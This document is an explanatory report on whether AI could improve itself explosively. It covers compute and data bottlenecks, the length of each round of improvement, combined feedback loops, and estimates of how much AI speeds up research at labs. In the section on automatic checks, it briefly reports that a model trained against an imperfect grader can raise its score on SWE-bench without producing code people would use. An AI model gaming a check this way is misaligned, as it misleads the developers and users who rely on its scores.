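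However, the relationship may not hold. Gundlach and colleagues did not train any model with more than 10^18 calculations, so the figures for leading models extrapolate their results by a factor of 100,000. They also used other studies' estimates for the contribution of better data and left out post-training.

An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues shows in an extreme form what such dependence on scale would mean. The usual formula for a model's capability is C = A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is the computing power used for training. Their alternative is:

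C = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, because after that a model is too small to benefit from them. T stays at 100 in the table.

| A | Usual formula | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

Capability cannot rise above T², however good the algorithms become. If A is already 10,000 and the laboratory increases its computing power tenfold, capability rises a hundredfold without any new research.

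This could badly mislead anyone estimating r. Suppose A is already well above T and training computing power triples every year. Capability then rises ninefold a year. An economist using the usual formula would attribute a factor of three to computing power and the other three to better algorithms. If the number of researchers had also tripled, the estimate of r would be 1, the threshold for an explosion. But the researchers contributed nothing. If computing power stopped growing, capability would stop growing too, so the true r for research on a fixed stock of chips would be 0.

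Real progress lies somewhere between the two formulas, and nobody knows where. Anson Ho says he knows of no estimate of r that treats larger training runs as a source of software progress, so all the existing estimates may overstate researchers' contribution. This correction is separate from the one for experiments, because a laboratory could have plenty of chips for testing ideas and still be unable to train a model large enough to use those ideas.

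Past dependence on scale might also reflect the laboratories' own choices. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies looked for algorithms that work in large models because they were building larger models every year. They had little reason to look for methods that get more out of small models, and without enough computing power they could not have checked which methods would suit a much larger one. An AI told to improve itself on a fixed number of chips would search for different methods, as some academic groups with few chips already do. Ho thinks that big gains without bigger training runs are probably hard to find, since otherwise someone would have found more of them, but this argument is weaker if few people were looking. Ho is also less sure that it applies to better training data, where the gains may depend less on scale.

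Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that the final training run for OpenAI's GPT-5 used less computing power than the one for GPT-4.5, a weaker model. Including experiments, though, developing GPT-5 probably took more computing power, given that OpenAI's projected spending on research computing power rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 is therefore evidence that progress can continue for a time without larger final training runs, but not that it can continue without more experiments.

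After reviewing this evidence for Epoch AI, Ho considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year at about 15%. That is within Davidson's range of 10–40%, although Ho expects computing power to be a strong bottleneck and Davidson argues against a hard one.

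## Whether data limits which abilities improve

An AI company can run short of training data as well as chips. It may use up the text that people have written, lack tasks whose answers a computer can check, or want to teach a model some kind of work that nobody has recorded. A shortage of text would slow improvement in almost everything a language model does. The other two shortages affect some abilities far more than others, so AI could improve quickly at programming while barely improving at running a hospital.

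### When the text runs out

If current trends continue, developers will be training language models on roughly all public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) made this forecast in *Will we run out of data?* by comparing the growth of training sets with the total stock of text. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028.

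Developers can get more from the same text by training on it repeatedly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites experiments in which up to four passes over a text taught a model almost as much as the same amount of fresh text, though further passes soon added little. Better training methods can reduce the need for new text further. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes experiments with only 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) and no limit on computing power. The best method combined repeated passes, larger models, stronger safeguards against memorising the text, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. It matched the standard method with about a fifth of the data. The paper predicts that the saving will last with more data, but leading models train on at least 50,000 times as many tokens as these experiments used.

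A person hears and reads roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood, according to Dwarkesh Patel's estimate in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, while a leading model needs tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel argues that larger models alone cannot close this gap. The standard formula for a language model's error adds one part that shrinks as the model grows and another that shrinks as the data grows. An infinitely large model would remove only the first part, which would let developers match today's performance with about a tenth of the data. The model would still need at least several thousand times as much data as a person.

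### Training data that a model makes for itself

Reinforcement learning can produce data that no person has written. A developer gives a model a programming problem and a set of tests, and the model writes hundreds or thousands of solutions. A computer runs the tests, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the solutions that passed. As the model improves, it can solve harder problems and learn from those too.

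The model has to succeed occasionally for this to work. If it solves a problem once in every 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, that chance falls to 0.1%, so it usually has nothing to learn from. This is why companies still pay experts for worked examples, which raise the success rate enough for training to begin. Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

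AI-generated training data can be better than anything people could have written, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Tom Davidson points out in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that experts already set problems they could not solve themselves.

The method suits some fields much better than others. The waits in the table are rough.

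| Field | What checks an attempt | Wait for a result | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Automated tests | Seconds to hours | Whether the code is easy to maintain |
| Mathematics | A program that verifies proofs | Seconds to hours | Whether the theorem matters |
| AI research | A training run | Minutes to months | Whether a gain survives in a larger model |
| Biology | An experiment or clinical trial | Days to years | Effects outside the conditions tested |
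| Management | The organisation's results | Months to years | What another decision would have achieved |

Another advantage of AI research is that AI companies do it themselves, so they can watch where a model fails, write new tasks and try again without asking anyone else for data. But Davidson notes that there is much less data showing good research judgement than good code. If skills learned on one task carry over poorly to others, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build separate tasks for most of what researchers do. He thinks this could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

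Automatic checks are unreliable even in coding. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) reports that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepts on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems. A model that trains against such a grader can raise its score without writing more code that anyone would use. Good training tasks also take work to build. Reed reports that an engineer at Mechanize, a company that makes them, may spend a week on a task that corrects a single failure in a leading model.

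### How much algorithmic progress is really data

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually count every gain that extra computing power does not explain, including gains from better data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data accounts for a large share of what people have called algorithmic progress, especially in recent years.

Millidge's main example compares Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with Meta's older Llama 2. He considers their designs and training set-ups practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast numbers of artificial mathematics problems, coding tasks and multiple-choice questions. Millidge likens Qwen3 to a child whose parents have coached it for one exam since birth. But Qwen3 was also trained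 on more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better data, and Millidge admits that he has no detailed evidence.

Epoch AI's Anson Ho also finds the usual explanation hard to believe. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but to him the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Better data and gains from scale would explain part of the difference. But some studies that tried to exclude models trained on other models' outputs still found very fast progress, so he isn't convinced that these factors account for all of it.

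Patel thinks the speed at which other companies catch up also supports Millidge's view. Openly available models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Rivals can collect a leading model's answers as training data, but they cannot copy its training methods that way. This evidence is suggestive at best, because methods also spread when researchers publish papers or change jobs.

Millidge proposed testing this directly by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same computing power. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on Patel's website, reports a similar experiment. It combined model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025 and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. In training runs of 10^19 calculations, the newest data cut the computing power needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest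 design cut it 3.7-fold.

Those gains would multiply to about 44-fold if they were fully independent, but the newest design and data together improved efficiency by only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. The data contributed more whichever change is counted first. The new design raised efficiency by only 25% once the data had improved, whereas the new data still raised it about fourfold once the design had improved.

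The result may not hold for leading models. A small model has little capacity to waste, so it benefits more from careful filtering. Many design changes help because they make very large training runs possible, and small runs cannot show that benefit. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning, so it supports Millidge's claim only for small models in pretraining.

If Millidge is right, the prospects for automation depend on where the better data comes from. Automated researchers are well suited to filtering data, because they can train small models on different selections and see which does best, but they would be selecting from a limited stock of text. Human experts are another, costly source. Millidge puts the 2025 revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply expert data, at about $1 billion each. Running more copies of an AI researcher doesn't give a company more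 human doctors or lawyers to learn from. Of these sources, only AI-generated data can grow along with the AI workforce.

The difference could determine whether progress accelerates. Suppose r is 1.5 and two-thirds of past gains came from data. If automated researchers can improve data as well as people did, r stays at 1.5. If they can improve only the algorithms, r falls to 0.5 and progress slows.

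Millidge moved his forecast for human-level AI slightly later because he thinks a system that needs so many examples for each skill still lacks a central part of human learning. He also sees signs that new designs and training methods have begun to contribute more to progress.

### Davidson's case that AI would learn to need less data

Davidson does not expect AI companies to collect millions of examples of every job. He expects automated researchers to make that unnecessary. His argument starts when AI working alone could advance AI research about as fast as people working alone, and it has four steps:

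1. Automated researchers keep improving software without a growing supply of data, because better software gets the same ability from less data and computing power.
2. They find a way for AI to learn new tasks from as few examples as people need, or fewer.
3. The new learning method also works outside the digital tasks on which they developed it.
4. Companies quickly collect the examples needed for each job. If 1,000 people recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from.

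He guesses that AI would then learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year.

Davidson sees two ways in which data would slow the first step. First, today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and a model that learns slowly may be worse at using the replacement than at using the transformer. Second, companies today improve data largely by drawing on human skill. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to construct better examples itself, perhaps by thinking for a long time about each one.

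He expects these problems to slow progress without preventing acceleration. In his example, AI would have taken four months to become somewhat better than people and one more month to become superintelligent. If a lack of human data makes each stage take 50% longer, they take six months and one and a half months, so the second is still much shorter than the first. He would be surprised if the whole explosion took more than twice as long.

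That conclusion holds only if the delay is about the same proportion at every stage. If the second stage took six times as long instead, both would last six months and the acceleration would disappear. Davidson reasons that neither stage can use human data, so its loss slows both equally. But this doesn't show that each further improvement in artificial data will take the same proportion of extra effort. Past estimates of r can't show this either, because they come from years when companies could still learn from people.

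The second step has some support from biology. People learn from far less language than AI does. Patel argues that evolution cannot have stored the missing knowledge in our genes, because the human genome takes up about three gigabytes while leading models take up terabytes. Evolution seems instead to have given us a better way of learning, but that doesn't show that AI researchers will find one quickly.

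A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that good research judgement in a changing field may itself require learning from few examples. If so, an explosion could not begin until AI had the ability that the explosion is supposed to produce. Davidson answers that people would keep doing the parts of research with little data, and that AI alone could get by through constant checking and enormous amounts of thought. Nobody has tested whether that would be enough.

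For the third step, Davidson distinguishes a trained model from the method that trained it. A neural network trained to play chess cannot play Go, but the AlphaZero method can train networks to play either game. Researchers designed the transformer for language, and it now also handles images, sound and robot control. Human brains evolved before anyone studied physics, yet people can learn it.

### Reed's case that the data has to come from the world

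Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could produce an AI that is good at everything. He argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that for most work there is plenty of commentary but no record of the work itself. A model may have read a lot of advice about the board game Dominion and still play it badly. Coding is an exception because the written code is a record of the work itself.

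A method that cuts the number of examples a model needs from a million to a thousand doesn't help a company that has none. Reed thinks simulation doesn't solve the problem either, because automated researchers can't score a task they don't understand. They might raise a model's score at running a simulated restaurant without making it any better at running a real one. Some information also doesn't exist until people act, such as how customers will respond to a product that has never been on sale. Reed concludes that broad superintelligence will require slow and expensive deployment throughout the economy.

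Much of this is compatible with Davidson's argument, since his fourth step also sends AI out to collect experience. Reed and Davidson disagree mainly about whether researchers can find a good general learning method before they have access to most real work. Reed thinks researchers need a varied set of real problems to compare methods. Davidson would develop a method on some digital tasks, then test it on very different ones, such as an online game or specialised accounting software, along with a few real jobs. If an AI using the method learned all of those quickly, he would expect it to learn other work too.

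Davidson's examples of transfer are weaker than they look. Chess and Go both have exact rules and clear winners, and researchers had large image collections for training transformers, so neither case involved a new field with little data and no reliable score. The human brain is a better example, but evolution selected brains for survival in the real world, a kind of test Reed says a data centre lacks.

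Reed's premise that the data doesn't exist, on the other hand, supports a delay more than a lasting barrier, because people can start recording work that nobody recorded before. The length of the delay will vary by job. Four months of recordings may cover most of what a shop assistant does, but even 300 years of experience collected in those four months would not show how a decision turned out if its result took five years to appear. Management and drug development could therefore lag well behind office work, even if AI learned as efficiently as people.

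Companies may also refuse to share their data. AI suppliers now win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Davidson expects exclusive agreements, under which a company's data trains an AI that only that company can use. This would protect the company's advantage, but AI would learn more slowly than if many companies pooled their data.

A deal to sell data to an AI company could fail even if it would raise the industry's total profit. Davidson imagines three sandwich suppliers that each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profit rises to $9. If only two sell, it rises to $5, but the supplier that held out gets $4 of that. This is more than the $3 it would get from an equal share of the $9, so each supplier is tempted to hold out.

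### Research skill can accelerate while other abilities lag

Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating narrow ability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad ability, which produces economic value. Only narrow ability feeds back into AI research in their model, so algorithmic progress accelerates if the growth exponent p is above 1, however little broad ability improves.

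Whether broad ability accelerates as well depends on how much it gains from better algorithms. Call this the pass-through, the percentage by which broad ability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. If a lack of data makes the pass-through shrink, it can cancel the acceleration. The condition is:

growth exponent p + elasticity of the pass-through > 1

The second term is negative if the pass-through shrinks as efficiency rises.

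Suppose p is 1.2, so each doubling of efficiency raises its growth rate by about 15%. The table compares a pass-through that shrinks by 7% per doubling (an elasticity of −0.1) with one that shrinks by 19% (−0.3). All growth rates start at 1.

| Growth rate | Start | After 10 doublings of efficiency | After 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Broad ability, pass-through shrinking 7% | 1 | 2 | 4 |
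| Broad ability, pass-through shrinking 19% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With the smaller decline, the sum is 1.1 and broad ability accelerates, though less than algorithms do. With the larger decline, the sum is 0.9 and broad ability ends up improving a quarter as fast as it did at the start, even though algorithms improve 16 times as fast. Reed in effect predicts a steep decline in the pass-through, while Davidson expects better learning methods to reverse any decline.

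Existing measurements provide little evidence about which is right. Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the pass-through is roughly constant for AI capabilities in general, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen steadily with the logarithm of computing power. But benchmarks are easiest to build for tasks people know how to score, so the index could keep rising even if AI made little progress at management or other work without a clear answer.

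The division between narrow and broad is also a simplification, because an acceleration that started in AI research would probably extend to mathematics, software and other work that computers can check. Cunningham and colleagues think this uneven acceleration is more likely in the near term than one across all abilities, and it would create different problems for society.

Narrow progress could still spill over into broad ability. One proposed example is a system that, while trying to improve its benchmark scores, discovers an algorithm that learns from few examples and keeps updating the model during use. A company could test for such spillover by taking a learning method developed only on code and mathematics and applying it to an unfamiliar job, with no more examples than a new employee would get. People who do that job would then judge the results against those of an older method given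 the same examples. A higher score on another benchmark would not be good evidence if the company had bought training data for it. A new proof or material, however valuable, would not be good evidence either, because a system can make discoveries in one field without getting better at learning any other.

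## How long each round of improvement takes

Even an AI researcher with all the chips and data it could use would need time to turn a discovery into a better AI. The laboratory has to test the idea, train a model that uses it, check the model and put it to work before the next round of research can benefit. Ord calls the length of one cycle of this feedback loop the *generation time*, by analogy with populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. The equation with the growth exponent p has no generation time, because improvement in it is continuous and every small gain immediately speeds up the next.

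Ord compares the loop of AI improving itself to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are thirty metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, and the volume rises a step each time it does. People often don't hear such short steps, and a continuous equation describes them well enough. But rounds of AI development can last months or years.

The table shows how much this matters when p is 2. Ability starts at 1 and improves each year by its own square, but the laboratory benefits only at the end of each round.

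| Length of a round | After 1 year | After 18 months | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 months | 3.7 | 19 | about 3,200 |
| 1 month | 6.9 | 5.9 million | a number with more than 360 digits |
| No delay | infinite | – | – |

If each round takes a fixed time, ability is finite at every date, because only a finite number of rounds can happen by then and each adds a finite amount. The monthly row shows that this alone does little to limit growth.

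### Rounds that shrink towards zero

In August 2026 Ord proved that growth in steps becomes singular if and only if the lengths of the infinitely many rounds add up to a finite time and the gains from those rounds add up without limit.

Capability could reach infinity in a finite time, a singularity, even if every round of improvement added the same amount. If the first round takes a month and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two months, so a system that gains one point per round would reach infinity by then. But if every round takes at least a day, no finite gain per round can produce a singularity.

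Ord illustrates how sharp the boundary is with two extreme systems. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n months and multiplies ability A by 2^A. If ability starts at 1, it has more than 600 digits after about two months but never becomes infinite. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n points to ability. This system gains about ten points in the first ten months, yet its ability reaches infinity after a little over eight years. The theorem can therefore be used to determine whether a curve has a singularity, but not which of two curves people should worry about first.

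Ord's condition is about generation time, not doubling time. Suppose every round takes three months, and successive rounds multiply ability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from three months to less than two weeks, but each round still takes three months, so there is no singularity.

### Solomonoff's four years, with a floor

Ray Solomonoff's 1985 example meets both conditions. Suppose computer speeds double every two years and AI takes over the research that makes them faster. After the first doubling, which takes two years, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. These times add up to four years, so computer speed in the model becomes infinite at year 4.

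Hans Moravec later found that the argument didn't need such steady doubling. The rounds still shrink quickly enough if the second generation of machines is four times as fast as the first, the third nine times and the fourth sixteen times, but not if these generations are only two, three and four times as fast.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make the new machines. The first four doublings take 3.75 years, as before. The fifth finishes at year 4, when speeds have risen 32-fold instead of becoming infinite. After that, speeds double four times a year, so growth is exponential at 16-fold a year, compared with about 41% a year before AI took over.

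A minimum length for each round doesn't by itself make growth exponential. Growth would eventually become linear if each three-month round added the same number of points, and it would stay faster than exponential, without reaching infinity in a finite time, if each round brought a larger percentage gain than the last. Exponential growth requires a constant percentage gain per round, which Ord finds quite plausible but nobody has measured.

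Solomonoff's starting assumption is also generous, because chips have become harder to improve and, as Ord points out, new manufacturing methods take time to put into production.

### From human speed to machine speed

Because each round of improvement must take some minimum time, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to pass through several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much steeper, because it now runs at machine speed. Eventually ability levels off near some limit.

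In a hypothetical example, each round of improvement doubles an AI's ability. The first round takes a year, and each later round is 30% shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Ability rises 128-fold in about three years as the rounds get shorter. It then doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold a year, until it nears its limit. Without the one-month minimum, ability would become infinite at 40 months. Someone who fitted a curve to the first 36 months would therefore find strong evidence for a singularity four months later, even though none would occur.

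An intelligence explosion could level off far below the best possible mind. Ord lists several limits it might reach first, including the limits of neural networks, the limits of silicon chips, and gaps in the training data. An explosion could also stall because of a flaw in the AI that started it, so two explosions might end at quite different levels.

### From a new prompt to a new model

Ord estimates that one round of self-improvement could in practice take anywhere from seconds to decades. The shortest rounds involve scaffolds, which are the prompts, tools and code that surround a model. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold in seconds, but the model underneath stays the same. Ord thinks this loop would soon run out of improvements, so in the terms of his theorem, its total gain is limited even though its rounds are short enough.

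Rebuilding the model takes far longer. According to Chan and colleagues, a training run can now take three months or more, which makes training the most significant delay in AI research. They know of no direct evidence on how much such delays would hold back an intelligence explosion.

Training runs have also been getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that the time spent training leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects runs to stop getting longer at about nine months, which the trend would reach around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) had put the maximum at 14 to 15 months in *The longest training run*. They reasoned that a company that starts later can use better chips and algorithms, and so overtake one that started too early.

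Such a limit arises because a training run that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. In a simple version of the argument, the two together improve threefold a year, and a run must use whatever was available when it started. Waiting a month then makes every remaining day of training almost 10% more productive. If the deadline is twenty months away, waiting a month uses up only 5% of the training time, so the company should wait. With five months left, it uses up 20%, so the company should already have started. The best length for the run is about 11 months. If chips and algorithms improved tenfold a year, it would be about five.

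Faster progress favours shorter training runs. If progress sped up tenfold from a rate of threefold a year, the best length for a run would fall from 11 months to about five weeks. A run that short would use only a tenth as much computation on the same chips, but at the new pace, better algorithms and chips would make up the difference in about two and a half months. This calculation is too optimistic if many algorithms help only in very large runs, because shorter runs would then lose some of the gains from research.

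A laboratory that doubles its algorithmic efficiency can train an equally good model in half the time, train a better one in the same time, or split the gain between the two. Because of this trade-off, retraining might delay an intelligence explosion without preventing it. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which its publisher, Forethought, describes as a rough research note, concludes that progress would still accelerate, but more slowly.

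The delay depends on how long training runs are at the start. In Forethought's spreadsheet model, an explosion that begins with 100-day runs takes about three times as long as one without retraining, and lasts more than ten months. If it begins with 30-day runs, it takes about twice as long and lasts more than seven months. Only very extreme assumptions gave shorter times. The note's mathematical analysis found a smaller delay because it assumed that laboratories would already have shortened their runs by the time the explosion was under way. Laboratories have been lengthening their runs, so the spreadsheet's larger delays are the better guide for an explosion that starts soon.

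### Whether post-training can avoid the long runs

A laboratory can also improve the same base model repeatedly through post-training. Chan and colleagues describe this as a possible way to avoid long training runs, but say it is unclear how much post-training can improve a model. They also expect more efficient training to help, since a system could reach a given level of ability with less training.

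Whether post-training rounds or full training runs set the long-term pace depends on how quickly the gains from one base model shrink. If the first round of post-training improved a model by 50%, the next by 25%, and each later round by half as much as the one before, even infinitely many rounds would leave the model less than 2.4 times as good as it was at the start. The laboratory would then need a new base model periodically, and the full training run would again set the long-term pace. If each round on the same base kept adding 10%, monthly rounds would triple ability every year without a new base model.

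A company can release new models more often than it completes a round of improvement. For example, it could divide its chips among three overlapping training runs, each lasting three months, and finish a new model every month. But the model that finishes in April began training in January, so its initial design couldn't draw on anything learned from the February and March models. The generation time is still at least three months, and each run gets only a third of the chips.

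Ord suggests that governments could require leading labs to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not when an improvement found by one model first helped the research that produced the next.

### Better chips and more chips

AI could also improve its own hardware, but these loops are slower. Chan and colleagues note that a laboratory can use better software almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. The delay depends on whether AI is designing a better chip for an existing factory or improving the manufacturing process itself. Ord's example of a loop that takes decades is developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's most advanced chips.

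A company can get more computing power without inventing anything, though, by buying more chips. Better AI earns more revenue, revenue buys computing power, and computing power makes better AI. Cunningham and colleagues say this is self-evidently already happening at individual AI companies. The same loop could run through the whole economy, with higher output paying for more investment. Economic growth also produces more data, which would help improve AI too.

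In principle, the money loop could accelerate AI even if nobody found another algorithm, but it would have to be very strong. If the extra money bought only training chips, doubling a company's chips would have to more than double its revenue.

### Why weak loops can accelerate together

Feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain accelerating growth can sustain it together, because a gain from any one of them boosts all the others. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out when growth accelerates in an economy where research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive and higher output funds more research. It accelerates if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

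Suppose an outside discovery improves AI by 10%. Better AI researchers eventually add another 6% through the software loop, and higher revenue eventually pays for chips that add another 5% through the money loop. Both figures allow for ideas getting harder to find.

| Loops at work | First gain | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 10% | 6% | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| Money alone | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
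| Both | 10% | 11% | 12.1% | 13.3% |

The software loop has a strength of 0.6 and the money loop 0.5. Either loop alone fades out, but their strengths add up to 1.1, so together they accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same kind of sum to AI.

With many sectors, the general test starts with the mixture of algorithms, chips, data and other stocks that would all grow at the same rate. Growth accelerates if 1% more of everything in that mixture makes all of it accumulate more than 1% faster. A sector that does little to improve itself can therefore still contribute a great deal by making other sectors more productive.

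Forecasting how soon the acceleration would be noticeable also requires knowing how long each loop takes, which the test doesn't measure. In the example, if gains take three months to return through software and two years to return through money, the yearly gain would take about seven years to double. If gains returned through money in six months instead, it would take less than three years. An estimate of the combined strength just above 1 is therefore compatible with almost any speed.

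In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to recent trends in AI, growth would become infinite within six years if AI did all software research and only 5% of the research in other sectors. The six years are better read as the time until the simulation would break down, because equations that ignore how long each round of improvement takes reach infinity more easily than a process made of steps, and factories can't keep turning out new chips in ever shorter rounds.

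The careers organisation 80,000 Hours suggests in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that the loops outside algorithmic research could still transform society, but over five to 20 years instead of a few months. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their main calculation partly because they expect those loops to be slower.

### How long the supply of chips can keep growing

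The supply of computing power is growing quickly for now. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. They warn that electricity, capital or the growth of the wider economy may limit this in future.

If computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, electricity and money would both run short. Computing power would rise 36-fold in three years. Even if each calculation took 30% less electricity every year, the chips would need about 12 times as much at the end as at the start. If OpenAI kept tripling its spending on computing power each year, the roughly $50 billion it has committed for 2026 would become $1.35 trillion in 2029. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies already invest more, as a share of American output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

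Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the time between planning it and having it. When Epoch AI made this estimate, OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of computing power, and that stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. Continuing that trend would give OpenAI a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. OpenAI's budget for 2026 has since grown faster than 2.2-fold, although the budget covers one year's spending, not the total stock of computing power.

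These lead times limit a laboratory's total stock of chips more directly than the size of its largest training run. Epoch AI thinks that training runs might still grow about fivefold a year, because a company can devote a larger share of its chips to them, but this can continue only briefly. If OpenAI's final training runs started from their 2024 share of about a tenth and grew fivefold a year while the whole research budget grew 2.2-fold, they would take up the entire budget in less than three years, leaving nothing for experiments. Making runs longer would help only a little. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and that contribution will end if runs stop getting longer once they reach nine months.

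If Epoch AI is right about lead times, the rounds of the money loop are getting longer as the sums increase, whereas singular growth requires them to get shorter. The loop could still accelerate if AI sped up the building of factories, power stations and data centres. That would take progress in physical work and in getting permits, where better software helps least.

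## How strong the feedback is now

One way to measure the strength of AI's feedback on its own development is to estimate each link in the loop and multiply the estimates. Another is to check whether AI is improving faster than it used to, and how much of any change is due to AI. The two methods have given different impressions. The best-known estimate from the first, published in September 2026, was below the strength needed to sustain an acceleration. Two months later, an outside team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

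### Multiplying the links

Cunningham and colleagues divide the loop into three links. Better models add to research effort, research effort improves algorithms, and better algorithms make better models. An acceleration sustains itself if

return to research effort × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

They assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, which gives a return to research effort, r, of about 1. They use 6.5 for the response of capability to algorithms, based on a comparison of models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with the computing power used to train them. Doubling that computing power adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, so multiplying it by 2.7, one unit on a natural logarithmic scale, adds 6.5. They assume that better algorithms raise the score in the same way.

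Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives about 0.15, so the loop would sustain an acceleration if each extra ECI point increased research effort by at least 15%. A point is a small step, equal to the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. To reach that threshold, switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

To estimate how much each point has raised AI's uplift to researchers, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. The newer model scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave researchers no uplift at the start of this period and a fourfold uplift at the end, the median answer in Anthropic's poll of its research staff. That is an increase of about 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the 15% threshold would have required an uplift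 of a little over ninefold.

A gain of 9% per point gives the loop a strength of about 0.6, the same as the software loop in the earlier example. Although that is below the threshold, an outside discovery that adds one point to a model's score would then lead to a total gain of about 2.5 points.

### How far the inputs could move the answer

In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. The table changes one input at a time.

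| Change to the calculation | Gain needed per ECI point | Gain observed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year, not 3-fold | 7% | 9% |
| Research effort grows 5-fold a year, not 3-fold | 23% | 9% |
| Response of capability to algorithms is 4, not 6.5 | 25% | 9% |
| True uplift is 2-fold, not 4-fold | 15% | 4% |
| Labour makes up a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |

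Only the tenfold growth in efficiency reverses the conclusion. The threefold figure leaves out post-training, so it could well be too low. But research effort is probably growing faster too. Cunningham and colleagues didn't know how laboratories divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents, so they assumed that effort tripled each year. The use of agents has since grown enormously. Combining a recent figure for efficiency with an old one for effort would make the return to research look too high.

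The 6.5 is too high if many new algorithms help only in larger models, because better algorithms would then add less to the score than extra computing power. The fourfold uplift is probably too high as well. It also measures what people produce, and people are only one input to research. If labour makes up a third of research effort, a fourfold increase in labour raises total effort only 1.6-fold. A smaller problem is that the staff were rating Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point gap is for Opus 4.8.

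On the other hand, 9% is probably much too low for the most recent points, because it is an average over all 16 and the gain per point is probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first ten points had added nothing and the last six had produced the whole fourfold uplift, each of those six would have added 26%.

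A later poll offers some evidence of such a rise. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the gain staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. Five successive increases of 15% amount to a doubling, so the latest gains met the threshold if the internal model scored less than five points above Mythos 5. If labour is a third of research effort, the gap would have to be less than two points. Exaggeration would not distort this comparison if it was by the same factor both times, but the figures come from informal polls and interviews, and the people asked may have changed.

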